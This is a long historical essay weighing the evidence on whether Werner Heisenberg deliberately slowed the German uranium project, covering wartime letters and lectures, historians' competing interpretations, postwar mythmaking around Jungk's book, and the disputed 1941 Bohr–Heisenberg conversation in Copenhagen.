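The most direct wartime evidence that Heisenberg held back is a letter that Rudolf Ladenburg, a German-born physicist at Princeton, wrote on 14 April 1941 to Lyman Briggs, head of the American government's uranium committee. Ladenburg reported that a colleague had arrived from Berlin a few days earlier with a message from a reliable man in a technical research laboratory. The colleague was Fritz Reiche, a physicist who had just got out of Germany, and the message came from Fritz Houtermans, who worked for the inventor Manfred von Ardenne.

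According to the message, many German physicists were working hard on the uranium bomb under Heisenberg's direction. Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as he could because he feared the catastrophic consequences of success. But he had to carry out his orders, and if the problem could be solved, the Germans would probably solve it soon, so the Americans should hurry.

Houtermans sent the message in April 1941, when Germany was winning the war, so it cannot be a postwar excuse. He could have been killed for sending it. He also paired the claim about Heisenberg with a warning that made the German project look more dangerous, an odd choice if he only wanted to protect a colleague's reputation.

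The letter's weakness is that it is hearsay. Ladenburg heard the story from Reiche, who heard it from Houtermans, and Ladenburg did not explain how Houtermans knew what Heisenberg wanted. Houtermans was not a member of the uranium project, though his friends Hans Suess and Hans Jensen were. He may have heard it from Heisenberg, Suess or Jensen, or he may have guessed.

The story also lost its more sympathetic half two weeks later, when the physicist Leo Szilard passed the news on to his colleague Isidor Rabi. In the sentence Walker quotes, Szilard wrote only that many German physicists were working on the bomb under Heisenberg.

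Houtermans later gave a different account of his views in 1941. *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024) describes what he told the physicist Constance Dilworth. He said that in autumn 1941 he had asked Weizsäcker, whom he then took for an anti-Nazi, to explain the whole state of the project to Bohr. He said he had also asked Weizsäcker to obtain absolution for the German physicists, since there was no danger of anyone using their work in the war. "No danger" in the autumn is hard to reconcile with "hurry" in April. Houtermans may have changed his mind in between, or his memory may have softened.

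Dilworth came away convinced that Houtermans was innocent and anti-Nazi. But in August 1941 Houtermans had also outlined a reactor for producing plutonium, in a paper Ardenne had requested. Houtermans was doing some of the work he warned the Americans about, so Heisenberg could in principle have done the same while being sincere about his fears.

Walker is firm that Heisenberg did not delay the project, either before April 1941 or afterwards, and says that his work on it is well enough documented to be sure. The best candidate for a counterexample is an experiment that Harteck attempted in the spring of 1940, which Popp and de Klerk (2023) describe in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*. Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide from the chemical industry to use as a moderator, and asked Heisenberg and Diebner to lend him all the uranium they had. They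 sent him 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. A recent calculation suggests that he would have needed between 12 and 20 tonnes of uranium oxide for a self-sustaining reaction. After the war Heisenberg admitted that he had opposed the experiment because Harteck wanted to "do the whole project at once".

If Heisenberg did this to prevent a bomb, it was real obstruction, and it came early enough to matter. But there are other good explanations. Walker writes that Heisenberg used all his prestige to prevent reactor experiments by Harteck and Bothe because he wanted to keep control of such experiments himself. It is also doubtful that 12 tonnes were available to lend. Popp and de Klerk put German production at about ten tonnes of uranium a year, and Germany obtained the large Belgian stocks only after the invasion of May 1940.

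The other wartime sign of reluctance is a private letter that Heisenberg wrote to a friend in October 1941. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* reports that he called it *Phantasterei*, "imagination run wild", to think of using atomic energy for large-scale destruction, although he did not exclude it for the distant future. The letter is good evidence of what he believed, because he wrote it before the Army made its decision and had no public to impress. (He was also a member of a secret project, so he may have been playing the subject down.)

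Heisenberg's October letter is about feasibility. Gottstein, who defends him, holds that by 1941 Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle but many years away, and the letter supports this. *New Insights?*, an article about the visit to Bohr, adds that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were very glad of this conclusion, because if a bomb had been feasible, they could hardly have refused to build it without being killed as saboteurs. The letter doesn't show that they were glad. It also fits poorly with Houtermans's message, because someone who thinks a weapon is a fantasy has little reason to slow down the work out of fear that it will succeed.

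### What the officials heard in 1942

On 27 November 1941 Heisenberg wrote a report on the state of the reactor work. He thought a self-sustaining reactor could now undoubtedly be built, and that the project must build one as quickly as possible. He asked for 5 to 10 tonnes of heavy water and the same amount of uranium metal. This counts against the claim that he was trying to delay a reactor. However, he did not mention explosives, although on 5 December the Army would ask the institute directors for the first time when it could expect weapons.

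Diebner and his colleagues were more open in the Army's report of February 1942. They explained that stray neutrons are present in any material, so one could set off a nuclear explosive by bringing enough of it together, "presumably about 10 to 100 kg". Once a first reactor worked, they wrote, engineers would have to make it practical, find military uses for it, such as driving ships and submarines, and produce an explosive.

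The estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms bears on the claim that the Germans gave up because they thought a bomb needed tons of uranium-235. Whatever Heisenberg believed, the Army officials who declined to fund an industrial effort had a range that included the amount actually needed.

It is less clear how much knowledge lay behind the figure. Walker infers that somebody must have calculated the critical mass at least once, but says that nobody has found the calculation. Popp and colleagues point out that the report's introduction and conclusion praise the prospects of plutonium, while the technical chapters between them contain no work on plutonium or on the physics of an explosion. Those chapters run to more than a hundred pages and draw on about 140 secret reports. They cover the fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but not the fission of uranium-235 by fast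 neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works.

Diebner and his colleagues seem to have been promoting a weapon that nobody was studying, which supports the view that there was no bomb project in any practical sense. But people who wanted to keep the Army from thinking about bombs probably wouldn't have written such an introduction.

Heisenberg described much the same prospect to senior officials on 26 February 1942, in a talk since translated as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. He compared neutrons in uranium to a human population, in which fission was a marriage that produced new neutrons and capture by uranium-238 was a death. In natural uranium the deaths far outnumber the births, so any population soon dies out. Enriching the uranium in uranium-235 raises the number of marriages. Alternatively, adding a moderator reduces the deaths by slowing neutrons quickly past the energies at which uranium-238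 is most likely to capture them.

He said that in pure uranium-235, almost no neutrons are captured without causing fission. In a large enough mass, few neutrons escape through the surface compared with the number produced inside, and all the energy comes out in a fraction of a second. He called uranium-235 an explosive "of unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain. He added that element 94 from a running reactor would very probably be just as powerful and much easier to obtain.

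David Cassidy, who wrote the introduction to the translation, judges that what Heisenberg said about bomb physics in the talk was correct in all essentials, except for his belief that a reactor would regulate its own temperature. Heisenberg gave no critical mass, but he correctly described the balance between the surface and the interior, three and a half years before he used a random-walk argument that confused Hahn at Farm Hall.

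He also told the regime about plutonium. Bernstein quotes that passage in a letter to The New York Review of Books and adds that one can only guess what would have happened in the German programme if Heisenberg had got a plutonium-producing reactor to work.

Walker thinks Heisenberg gave the lecture to win support for the project. The Army was withdrawing, and Harteck and Weizsäcker had received call-up orders that well-connected colleagues had to get reversed. After the war Heisenberg said he had adapted the talk to what a Reich minister could understand. The motive is believable, and it makes the lecture poor evidence that he wanted officials to order a bomb. It also means he was willing to risk their ordering one to keep his colleagues and his funding.

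By the time Heisenberg spoke to Speer on 4 June 1942, the project had a secure new home. Karlsch and Walker quote the only sentence about weapons in the text of his talk. Heisenberg said that once a reactor existed, it "does not appear impossible" that it would one day lead to explosives more than a million times as effective as existing ones. Walker sees growing ambivalence in the quieter tone. But Heisenberg ended by stressing that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, and he said that if the war with America lasted several more years, nuclear energy might one day suddenly play a decisive role in it. If he wanted to discourage the armaments minister, it would have been unwise to tell him this.

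According to a famous story, Heisenberg was asked how big an atomic bomb would be and answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. A piece of uranium that size would weigh some tens of kilograms, so the story, if true, would show that he had roughly the right figure in 1942. The story first appeared in a book by David Irving in the 1960s, and the prepared text of the lecture cannot confirm it because it does not include replies to questions.

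The evidence for what Heisenberg asked of Speer is much weaker than the evidence for what he told him. Heisenberg's own account, that he deliberately asked for little, dates from 1967. Popp and de Klerk add an exchange about cyclotrons, the particle accelerators the Americans had used to make the first traces of plutonium. Speer offered to use all his powers to build cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones, but Heisenberg declined because the Germans lacked experience.

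Popp and de Klerk call this answer "completely nonsensical", since Bothe was already building a cyclotron and his colleague Wolfgang Gentner had learned how to build them in California. But Bothe's machine took six years to finish, so a cautious adviser with no hidden motive might have given the same answer. The account of this exchange is also a recollection, from Speer's memoirs.

Heisenberg's later reticence is more striking. In May 1943 he lectured at Hermann Göring's academy for aeronautical research. By then the regime was seriously looking for wonder weapons, and few audiences would have been more receptive, but he did not mention explosives. In April 1944 Albert Vögler, the industrialist who presided over the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, asked him directly whether the experiments had brought them closer to making "energy bombs", but no reply survives.

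This looks deliberate, at least in the lecture, but fear would explain it just as well as conscience. Abraham Esau, who ran the project for the Reich Research Council before Gerlach, had warned the scientists against talking too much about a bomb. He told them "you are lost" if they still had none two years later.

### How historians read the same papers

In *War on Heisenberg*, a review of Powers's book, the molecular biologist Max Perutz asked whether the German physicists made no bomb "because they wouldn't or because they couldn't". *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) quotes an unqualified version of each answer. Powers writes that Heisenberg "killed" the project rather than merely standing aside and letting it die. Rose writes that if Heisenberg had been able to produce an atomic bomb, "he certainly would have done so".

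Powers relies in part on Ladenburg's letter. Walker agrees that the letter is an important source for Heisenberg's mixed feelings but denies that it shows resistance to Hitler, because the institute's papers show that Heisenberg neither delayed his group's results nor kept them secret. The February lecture is an especially serious problem for Powers, because Heisenberg told a roomful of officials about plutonium, which someone trying to stop the project had no need to do.

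Rose argues that Heisenberg sympathized with the regime's aims but was not competent to serve them. There is some evidence for the sympathy. According to a letter that the astronomer Gerard Kuiper wrote in June 1945, Heisenberg told a colleague in the occupied Netherlands in 1943 that democracy could not develop the energy to rule Europe, which left Germany and Russia, and that Germany might then be the lesser evil. However, Todorov's *Werner Heisenberg* records that he never joined the Nazi party and that in 1934 he refused to sign a public declaration of support for Hitler. A man with these views might well have wanted Germany to win. Whether he would have built a bomb for it is hypothetical, and Rose's certainty about the answer has no more support than Weizsäcker's at Farm Hall.

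The charge of incompetence depends largely on what Heisenberg wrote in December 1939. Rose argues that he was already thinking of critical mass in terms of the random walk that he later described to Hahn. Meyer and Schwarz went back to the report and found something else. Heisenberg had imagined a sphere of uranium with a source of neutrons inside it, and derived a formula for the ratio of neutrons leaving the sphere to neutrons supplied by the source:

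n′/n = 1 / cos(R/l)

Here n′ is the number of neutrons that escape each second, n is the number the source emits each second, R is the radius of the sphere, and l is the diffusion length, a distance that depends on how neutrons travel and multiply in the material. The ratio n′/n becomes infinite at the critical radius, where R equals π/2 times l and the reaction no longer needs a source. At half the critical radius, about 1.4 neutrons escape for each one the source emits, and at nine-tenths of it, about 6.4 do.

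According to Meyer and Schwarz, Rose misread n as the neutrons that fission produces inside the uranium, and his link between the report and the random walk depends on this misreading. If they are right, Heisenberg had the correct method from the beginning but worked it out for reactors and did not apply it to a bomb. They also suggest that he used the random walk at Farm Hall only to simplify the explanation for Hahn, a chemist. This is less convincing, because Heisenberg told Hahn in the same conversation that he had never worked the problem out.

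Walker rejects both Powers's claim that the scientists resisted and Rose's claim that they were incompetent. In his view, they did good work on a modest scale, and the state reasonably decided not to pay for an industrial effort. Whether they tried to build atomic bombs depends on what "try" means. In a passage that Popp and colleagues quote, Walker writes that the Nazi state did not try if trying requires a huge industrial effort, but that the scientists did if it means working as hard as they could with the materials they had.

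Popp and colleagues "disagree sharply" with the second half of this, which also fits poorly with what Walker wrote in 2005. He and Karlsch wrote then that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker "did not try as hard as they could" to create nuclear weapons. They were comparing the two with Diebner and Gerlach. Karlsch believes that a group under Diebner tested a small nuclear device in Thuringia in March 1945, and Walker accepted this as an example of a real effort. Popp and colleagues dismiss such devices as impossible. If there was no test, there is much less reason to say that Diebner's group was trying and Heisenberg's was not.

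Popp has held two positions. In 2023 he and de Klerk listed twelve peculiarities of the project. For example, German institutes had almost no cyclotrons. None of the about 370 tonnes of captured Belgian uranium oxide that reached Germany went to the project. Competing groups divided up the heavy water, although pooling it might have produced a chain reaction. All of this delayed the work, and Popp and de Klerk concluded that it could not be a coincidence: "There must have been a strategy." They thought Heisenberg, and to some extent the Army, had avoided success so that no politician would demand a bomb.

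This is a weak inference. A list of things that slowed a project down will always seem to suggest restraint, and low priority, rivalry and secrecy would produce most of the items on this one. At least one item also has a better explanation. Popp and de Klerk argue that the experimenters never meant to reach a chain reaction, because their reactors had no control rods. Walker attributes the poor safety precautions to Heisenberg's mistaken belief that a reactor regulates itself. In February 1942, Heisenberg told the officials that the arrangement "will stabilize itself at a certain temperature".

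Popp and de Klerk were more careful when they wrote with the physicist Cameron Reed in 2026. They hold that the German scientists "neither tried nor failed to produce a bomb", because nobody ever started a bomb project. The uranium project explored what the new source of energy might offer. No German physicist worked out how a bomb would function. Popp, de Klerk and Reed suggest one reason may be that some wanted to keep their distance from a brutal regime, but add, "We will never know."

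Popp and colleagues' study of what a bomb would have taken is more useful for judging claims of restraint than their remarks on motive. A uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, since the American enrichment plants alone cost about $1.2 billion. Plutonium was a little more realistic. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, so a 100-megawatt reactor would have needed about 80 days to make the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. But Germany produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, while the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which ran at only 4 megawatts, held about 100 tonnes. Popp and colleagues conclude that a few German plutonium bombs were just conceivable by 1944 if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940.

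Weizsäcker told the Army about the new explosive that summer. Nearly all the wartime signs of second thoughts come later, in Houtermans's message of April 1941, the changed language of that August, and the quieter lectures of 1942 and 1943. Harteck's experiment is the possible exception. The physicists could not have known that they were passing a deadline, and their later reluctance may have been sincere, but by the time they showed it, there was much less left to prevent.

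### What can ignorance prove?

Critics of the *Lesart* argued that Heisenberg had not refused anything because he was ignorant, while Bethe argued from the same ignorance that Heisenberg was not working on a bomb. Both arguments depend on how much the Germans understood, which historians still dispute.

In his 2024 book, Walker concedes that Heisenberg had no comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942, but adds that nobody in Britain or the United States had one either. Reed (2025) rejects the comparison in his review, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. He cites Frisch and Peierls's memorandum of March 1940, the British MAUD committee's report of mid-1941, and an American committee's report of November 1941. No known German paper is comparable to these documents, which cover not only the critical mass but also the size of the explosion, how to trigger it, how to keep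 it from going off too early, and how to surround the core with a tamper, a heavy shell that reflects escaping neutrons back in.

Reed has the stronger argument, although the word "comprehensive" makes Walker's claim partly defensible. But the Americans had not been far ahead for long. Popp and colleagues note that in May 1941 the same American committee was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons.

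Reed also thinks it is largely pointless to ask what Heisenberg understood, because Germany could not have built a bomb anyway. That is a fair point about why there was no German bomb, but his understanding still matters for judging what he later said about his motives, because it determines what he could have refused to do. On the evidence of 1942, he knew which materials would explode and how one might get them, but he had not worked out how much a bomb needed, and nobody in the project had studied how to detonate one. The claim that they knew how to build a bomb and refused is therefore false. They didn't know how but could have found out, since Heisenberg had the necessary mathematics by 1939 and produced a sound theory within about a week in August 1945.

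Several Allied scientists reached the same conclusion as Bethe during the war by reading German publications. Popp and colleagues count some 500 wartime German publications on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls followed the journals for the British and found the results reassuring. Soviet scientists inferred from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published in 1943 that Germany was not building a bomb. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, looked at a new German paper on the half-life of uranium-238. He warned that it might reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance", but taken at face value it suggested that the Germans were far behind. These readers had no interest in excusing Heisenberg, and they were right that he was not designing a bomb, but they had no way of knowing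 why.

The playwright Michael Frayn, whom Popp and de Klerk quote, suggests that if Heisenberg withheld the fatal knowledge, he withheld it from himself. This is possible, because people do avoid finding things out. One test is whether he was equally careless about matters that raised no moral difficulty.

Heisenberg neglected the reactor as well as the bomb. He never corrected his belief that a reactor would regulate itself, although it would have exposed him and his colleagues to dangerous radiation if a large experiment had succeeded. He stayed with flat plates of uranium for years because they made the calculations easier, while Diebner's cubes gave better results and his own colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker recommended cylinders. Walker thinks Heisenberg lost interest in the theory once he had finished his first reports. Popp and de Klerk would answer that neglecting the reactor was part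 of the same avoidance, since a working reactor leads to plutonium. But a moral objection to bombs gave him no reason to keep a mistaken belief that could have killed the experimenters. Boredom explains his neglect of both the reactor and the bomb, while a moral objection explains at most his neglect of the bomb.

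## How did the story change after the war?

In his first public account of the wartime work, an article published in German in 1946 and in *Nature* a year later, Heisenberg only hinted that the physicists had steered the project. In the German text, quoted in Schäfer's *Plutoniumbombe und zivile Atomkraft* (2013), he added that the experts had not tried to get the highest leadership to commit industry to making bombs. This is a weak claim, since the physicists could have refrained from asking for that commitment without refusing to build a bomb. Ten years later, German readers could buy a bestseller in which the same physicists had followed their consciences and tried to keep the bomb from being built. Heisenberg did little to stop this version of the story, though he had not written it himself.

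### Goudsmit's attack

Goudsmit published *Alsos*, his memoir of the mission that captured the physicists, in 1947. He wrote that some of the younger men had hit upon "a brilliant rationalization of their failure", denying that they had ever tried to make an explosive. Their "new theme song", as he called it, was that Germany had worked on uranium for peace and the Allies for destruction. His source was the Farm Hall reports, which were still secret. Dahn notes in Physics Today that Goudsmit was cagey about his source, so readers could not check his account.

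Goudsmit was largely right about the theme song, but he also claimed that Heisenberg and his colleagues had "completely missed the basic principle of the atom bomb" and had not understood that plutonium was an explosive. The claim about plutonium was wrong, because Weizsäcker had offered the Army a reactor-made explosive in 1940 and Heisenberg had described plutonium to a roomful of officials in February 1942.

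According to Schäfer, this put the two men in a bind. They had to insist that they had known about plutonium to defend their honour as scientists, but it was politically wiser to say that they had held back. They made both claims, and in 1948 and 1949 Heisenberg published corrections in newspapers ranging from the *Schwäbische Donau-Zeitung* to *The New York Times*.

Goudsmit probably helped the story he was attacking by understating what Heisenberg had known. Scientists can't claim credit for holding back from building a bomb if they didn't know how to build one. Once Heisenberg could show that he had known more than Goudsmit allowed, readers had to ask why he had not used the knowledge, and conscience was one possible answer. The best proof of what he and Weizsäcker had known was in the papers that told the Army and the ministries about explosives, which most readers could not see. The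 argument died down around 1949, as the Cold War began.

### Jungk's heroes

Robert Jungk, a German Jewish journalist who had fled the Nazis, revived the story in 1956 with *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, one of the first histories of the atomic age. He had interviewed physicists in several countries. Weizsäcker met him in his Göttingen study and gave him some unfinished remarks from 1945 on the bomb, along with unpublished notes on *Alsos*.

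Jungk wrote that it seemed paradoxical that physicists living under a sabre-rattling dictatorship had obeyed their consciences and wanted to prevent atomic bombs, while their colleagues in the democracies, who had no coercion to fear, had with few exceptions put all their energy into building them. When the English translation appeared in 1958, Hans Bethe immediately disputed that moral reasons had held Heisenberg and Weizsäcker back.

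Heisenberg had read the book in November 1956, while ill in bed. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, he praised it as "fine and interesting" and sent a list of corrections. In one important correction, he wrote that he did not want Jungk to think he had been in the resistance, and that he had "always felt very ashamed" before the men who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, some of whom had been his friends.

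This clear denial counts in his favour. But as Schäfer points out, Heisenberg also told Jungk in the same letter that only people who appear to go along with a dictatorship can really resist it. A sympathetic journalist could easily take that as a modest hint. Heisenberg also corrected the name of a village and the name of the novelist he had read at Farm Hall (Trollope, not Smollett), but he skipped the pages containing the book's main claim, that the Germans had wanted to prevent the bomb.

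Weizsäcker wrote to Jungk in January 1957, objecting to his criticism of the American physicists Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer but not to his praise of the Germans. Many years later he explained that after Goudsmit's "completely absurd" accusations, the Germans had simply been grateful when someone saw that their motives had not been bad. His explanation is easy to believe, and it means that the story could grow without anyone telling a new lie, because the people best placed to correct it had good reason not to.

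### What Jungk printed

In December 1956 Jungk asked Heisenberg for more about his wartime conversation with Bohr in Copenhagen, and said he hoped his book would clear up "the myth of the 'Nazi' Heisenberg" in America. Heisenberg answered in January with a long account. Jungk first printed an extract in the Danish edition of 1957.

Heisenberg's defenders have complained about this extract, though not always accurately. Gottstein writes in *New Insights?* that Jungk published "only the laudatory part", but the extract must also have included Heisenberg's description of the conversation, because Bohr read it in the Danish edition and drafted a reply. Jungk also kept some of Heisenberg's doubts. Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science at Harvard, quotes the printed version, in which Heisenberg warns that he "may be wrong after such a long time" and says only that the talk "probably"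 began as he describes.

But Holton, quoted in the American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, also says that Jungk chose not to print "significant parts" of the letter. Two passages in the full text are hard to reconcile with the heroic story. In one, Heisenberg calls his account "an after the fact analysis of a very complicated psychological situation" and doubts that every point can be accurate. In the other, he admits that the Americans had a far better chance of getting a bomb than the Germans, so a proposal that both sides should stop was, "if one wants to exaggerate the point, a proposition in favor of Hitler". Jungk's readers would have needed that sentence to judge what kind of principle Heisenberg was acting on.

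### A real refusal

In the Göttingen Declaration of 12 April 1957, eighteen leading West German scientists said they would not take part in any way in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for its new army. Weizsäcker started the protest and wrote most of the text. Heisenberg, Hahn, Laue, Gerlach and Wirtz, who had all been at Farm Hall with him, also signed it.

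Nobody doubts this refusal, which the signatories made in public, against their own government's policy, while the question was still open. Walker argues that the declaration and Jungk's book reinforced each other. After the physicists refused nuclear weapons in 1957, people found it easier to believe that the physicists had not wanted to build them in 1942. The book in turn made it look as if the signatories had consistently supported civilian research and rejected weapons under both governments.

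The inference is natural but weak. In 1957 the physicists were famous men in a democracy, they had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and they risked a quarrel with a chancellor. None of that was true in 1942. People can also change their minds. Schäfer, who once worked under Weizsäcker, sees a learning process of about eighteen years, from secret work towards a German bomb in 1939 to public resistance in 1957. A man who had changed his mind would have had at least as much reason to sign as one who had always been opposed, so we cannot tell from the signature which he was.

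Jungk treated it as proof of consistency. In a new afterword, which Schäfer dates to 1958, he praised the signatories for staying true to the "resistance" they had practised in the Third Reich "under the greatest dangers". He had received Heisenberg's denial more than a year earlier.

### Bagge's diary

Bagge and Diebner did not sign the declaration. Both had been members of the Nazi party, and Schäfer thinks this was the main reason they were left out. In May 1957 they published their own short history of the uranium project, including Bagge's diary from Farm Hall.

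Dahn compared the printed version of Bagge's diary with the original, which survives on microfilm, and calls the printed version "doctored". He thinks someone carefully edited the entries for 7 and 10 August 1945 to suggest that the Germans knew a bomb was possible but never seriously considered building one. In the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to support work on isolating uranium-235. In the printed entry for 7 August, which Schäfer quotes, some "leading men" merely had a low opinion of isotope separation and tolerated it on the sidelines.

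Bagge's grievance is still in the printed text, but it is much milder. His original complaint makes sense only if he thought uranium-235 had been worth having, and in wartime its obvious use was in a bomb. Without the microfilm, historians would probably have treated the printed text as a record from August 1945, although parts of it date from 1957.

The rest of the book does not fit the heroic story very well. Bagge and Diebner wrote that people in Germany had known since mid-1940 that a bomb was feasible and that either uranium-235 or element 94 (plutonium) could serve as the explosive. According to them, some leading physicists then saw no need to hurry with isotope separation, because a working reactor would soon supply enough plutonium. If so, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker neglected one route to a bomb because they preferred another. Schäfer accepts this account. But Bagge and Diebner had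 an old grudge, and Bagge had worked on isotope separation himself, so they are not neutral witnesses. The book received far less attention than the declaration.

### Who misled whom?

Jungk eventually retracted his story. In his 1990 introduction to the German edition of a book by Walker, he wrote that he had helped spread the "myth" of passive resistance because he had thought too highly of these impressive men. In his 1993 memoirs, he called his book an "example of the temptation of wishful thinking in history". He also wrote that none of the atomic scientists he interviewed had misled him as much as Weizsäcker, though "perhaps unintentionally".

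Weizsäcker told *Die Zeit* in 1992 that Jungk had come up with the idea of an agreement not to build the bomb, and that he himself had always considered it an exaggeration. Jungk replied that Weizsäcker had been telling people the story for years before they met. The Farm Hall transcripts support Jungk on the general claim, since Weizsäcker offered his colleagues the moral explanation on the night of Hiroshima. They do not show him claiming that there had been a conspiracy, so the more dramatic parts may well be Jungk's.

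In a June 1993 interview, Weizsäcker was less sure of himself. He said he might have lied consciously somewhere, or repressed things and lied unconsciously.

### Two memories of Copenhagen

The most disputed part of Jungk's story is a private conversation in which Heisenberg spoke to Bohr about the military use of fission. It took place in occupied Copenhagen in the third week of September 1941, when Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were there for a conference at the German scientific institute. Bohr and his staff boycotted the conference.

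In his letter of January 1957, Heisenberg says the conversation took place on an evening walk, and that he spoke in allusions because he knew the Germans were watching Bohr. As he remembers it, he first asked whether physicists ought to work on uranium in wartime. Bohr, startled, asked whether Heisenberg really thought fission could be used for weapons. Heisenberg answered that it could in principle, but only with an enormous technical effort, which one could hope nobody would manage during the war. Bohr was so shocked that he took this to mean Germany had made great progress. Heisenberg then asked whether all physicists might agree not to attempt a bomb, and Bohr thought it hopeless.

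Bohr never replied in public. After his death, his family found a draft letter to Heisenberg in his copy of Jungk's book. They had meant to keep it and ten other documents closed until 2012, but released them all in February 2002 because Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* had caused so much speculation. Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956* reproduces the draft, which Bohr actually wrote in late 1957 or early 1958.

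Bohr told Heisenberg that he was "greatly amazed to see how much your memory has deceived you". He recalled that they had talked in his room at the institute, not on a walk. Heisenberg had spoken vaguely, but had given Bohr the impression that the Germans, with Heisenberg in charge, were doing all they could to develop atomic weapons. Heisenberg had also said there was no need to discuss details, since he had spent two years on little else. Bohr had listened in silence. He had already lectured on the possibility of a bomb in Birmingham in June 1939, so if he had seemed shocked, it was at the news that Germany was racing to be first.

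*Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (Physics Today, 2002) quotes other drafts in which Bohr recalled Heisenberg saying that atomic weapons might decide the war if it lasted long enough. Bohr also wondered who in the German government had authorized Heisenberg to talk about such things.

Heisenberg and Bohr both say that Heisenberg brought the subject up, spoke vaguely, and told Bohr that a bomb was possible. Bohr also accepted that the visitors had come partly to make sure that he and his colleagues were safe. The two men disagree about where they talked, how Heisenberg described the German work, and what upset Bohr, but their most serious conflict is over the proposed agreement. Bohr's son Aage Bohr denied in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967) that the Germans had mentioned any such plan, either on this visit or on a later one by Hans Jensen.

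### How good were the memories?

Heisenberg dated the visit to about the end of October, more than a month after it took place. He was also unreliable about similar conversations. In 1956 he told Jungk that an emissary of Göring's had asked him in 1944 whether the Americans might soon drop an atomic bomb, and that he had called it very unlikely but not impossible. At Farm Hall he had already recalled being asked this, but on successive days he gave opposite accounts of his answer. These may have been three conversations, or one that he remembered in three ways.

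Bohr claimed to remember every word, yet in the first draft he reported an impression and quoted nothing Heisenberg said. Finn Aaserud, who introduced the documents in the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, warns that Bohr wrote all of them at least sixteen years after the meeting, mostly in response to other people's books and questions. He adds that Bohr repeatedly got the date wrong. Elsewhere Aaserud writes that in 1941 Bohr did not think anyone could build a bomb in the foreseeable future. If so, it would have been news to Bohr that Heisenberg, after two years of study, thought otherwise, and Heisenberg may have been partly right about what startled Bohr.

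Holton thinks that Bohr had no reason to misremember. This is a little generous, because in Jungk's version Bohr was the man who had let a chance to prevent nuclear weapons go by. But the core of Bohr's account is older than Jungk's book. In the Niels Bohr Archive's *Notes in Erik Bohr’s handwriting, 1954*, another of his sons recorded that Heisenberg had given a confidential report on German preparations for atomic weapons, and that Bohr had immediately tried to pass it on to England through Sweden. (The notes first put the visit in 1940.)

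Heisenberg's talk to Speer in June 1942 also supports Bohr on one point. Heisenberg said there that nuclear energy might decide a long war, which is close to what Bohr remembered him saying nine months earlier. Bohr is unlikely to have seen the text of the talk.

Critics have embellished their story too. In Physics Today's *Heisenberg's Message to Bohr*, a letter writer recalls hearing around 1960 that Bohr was furious at an "outright lie" by Heisenberg and his friends. In the drafts, Bohr wrote only that Heisenberg's memory had deceived him. He may have spoken more harshly in private, but this account is second-hand and was recalled some forty years later.

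### What people wrote at the time

The source closest to the event is a letter Heisenberg wrote to his wife on three evenings during the visit. The New York Review of Books published it in 2003. He did not mention bombs, which is unsurprising because the project was secret, and he promised to tell her everything when he got home.

On Tuesday Heisenberg sat alone with Bohr for a long time, and after midnight Bohr and his son Hans walked him to the streetcar. Heisenberg found it hard that even a great man like Bohr could not entirely separate "thinking, feeling, and hating". He returned on Wednesday, and it "automatically became my assigned part to defend our system". He was amazed at how much hatred or fear there was in Copenhagen, considering how well the Danes were living. On Saturday he and Weizsäcker spent a pleasant evening at Bohr's, where Bohr read aloud and Heisenberg played a Mozart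 sonata.

The letter supports Bohr's memory that Heisenberg defended Germany and could not see why the Danes kept their distance, and Heisenberg's memory that he visited Bohr at home. It also suggests that the friendship did not break immediately, unless the conversation that broke it came at the very end of the visit. Weizsäcker later placed that conversation on the Langelinie, a promenade by the harbour. According to the letter, he and Heisenberg walked there on the Thursday morning, apparently without Bohr, so Weizsäcker may have mixed up two walks.

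In March 1941, six months before the visit, Weizsäcker reported to the Army that Bohr seemed unaware of the German uranium work. So one of the two visitors had already misled Bohr and reported on him. The report also makes Bohr's alarm easier to understand. If Weizsäcker had judged him correctly, Bohr first learned of the German programme in September, from the project's leading theorist.

### Can both accounts be true?

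Gottstein argues that the two accounts are "complementary". In 1969 he asked Heisenberg about the visit and dictated the answer into a recorder straight afterwards. In his reading, Heisenberg meant to say first that a bomb was possible, then that it would be very difficult and take years, and finally that physicists could use those years to agree not to build one, but Bohr stopped listening after the first point. Each man then remembered correctly what he had meant or understood. This fits well with Bohr's last draft, in which he wrote that the conversation had been brief because of his own caution.

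Holton rejects any attempt to reconcile the two accounts and says that Bohr contradicts "every major point" in Heisenberg's published version. That goes too far, given how much the two men agree on. But Gottstein's reconciliation conflicts with Heisenberg's own account. Gottstein says that Heisenberg never had a chance to ask his question, or even to add that a bomb would be technically difficult. In his letter to Jungk, Heisenberg recalls doing both, and recalls Bohr's answer. Gottstein can reconcile him with Bohr only by giving up the part of Heisenberg's story that made the visit look like a peace mission. That leaves an intention that Heisenberg never voiced, and the only evidence for it is what he and those close to him said later.

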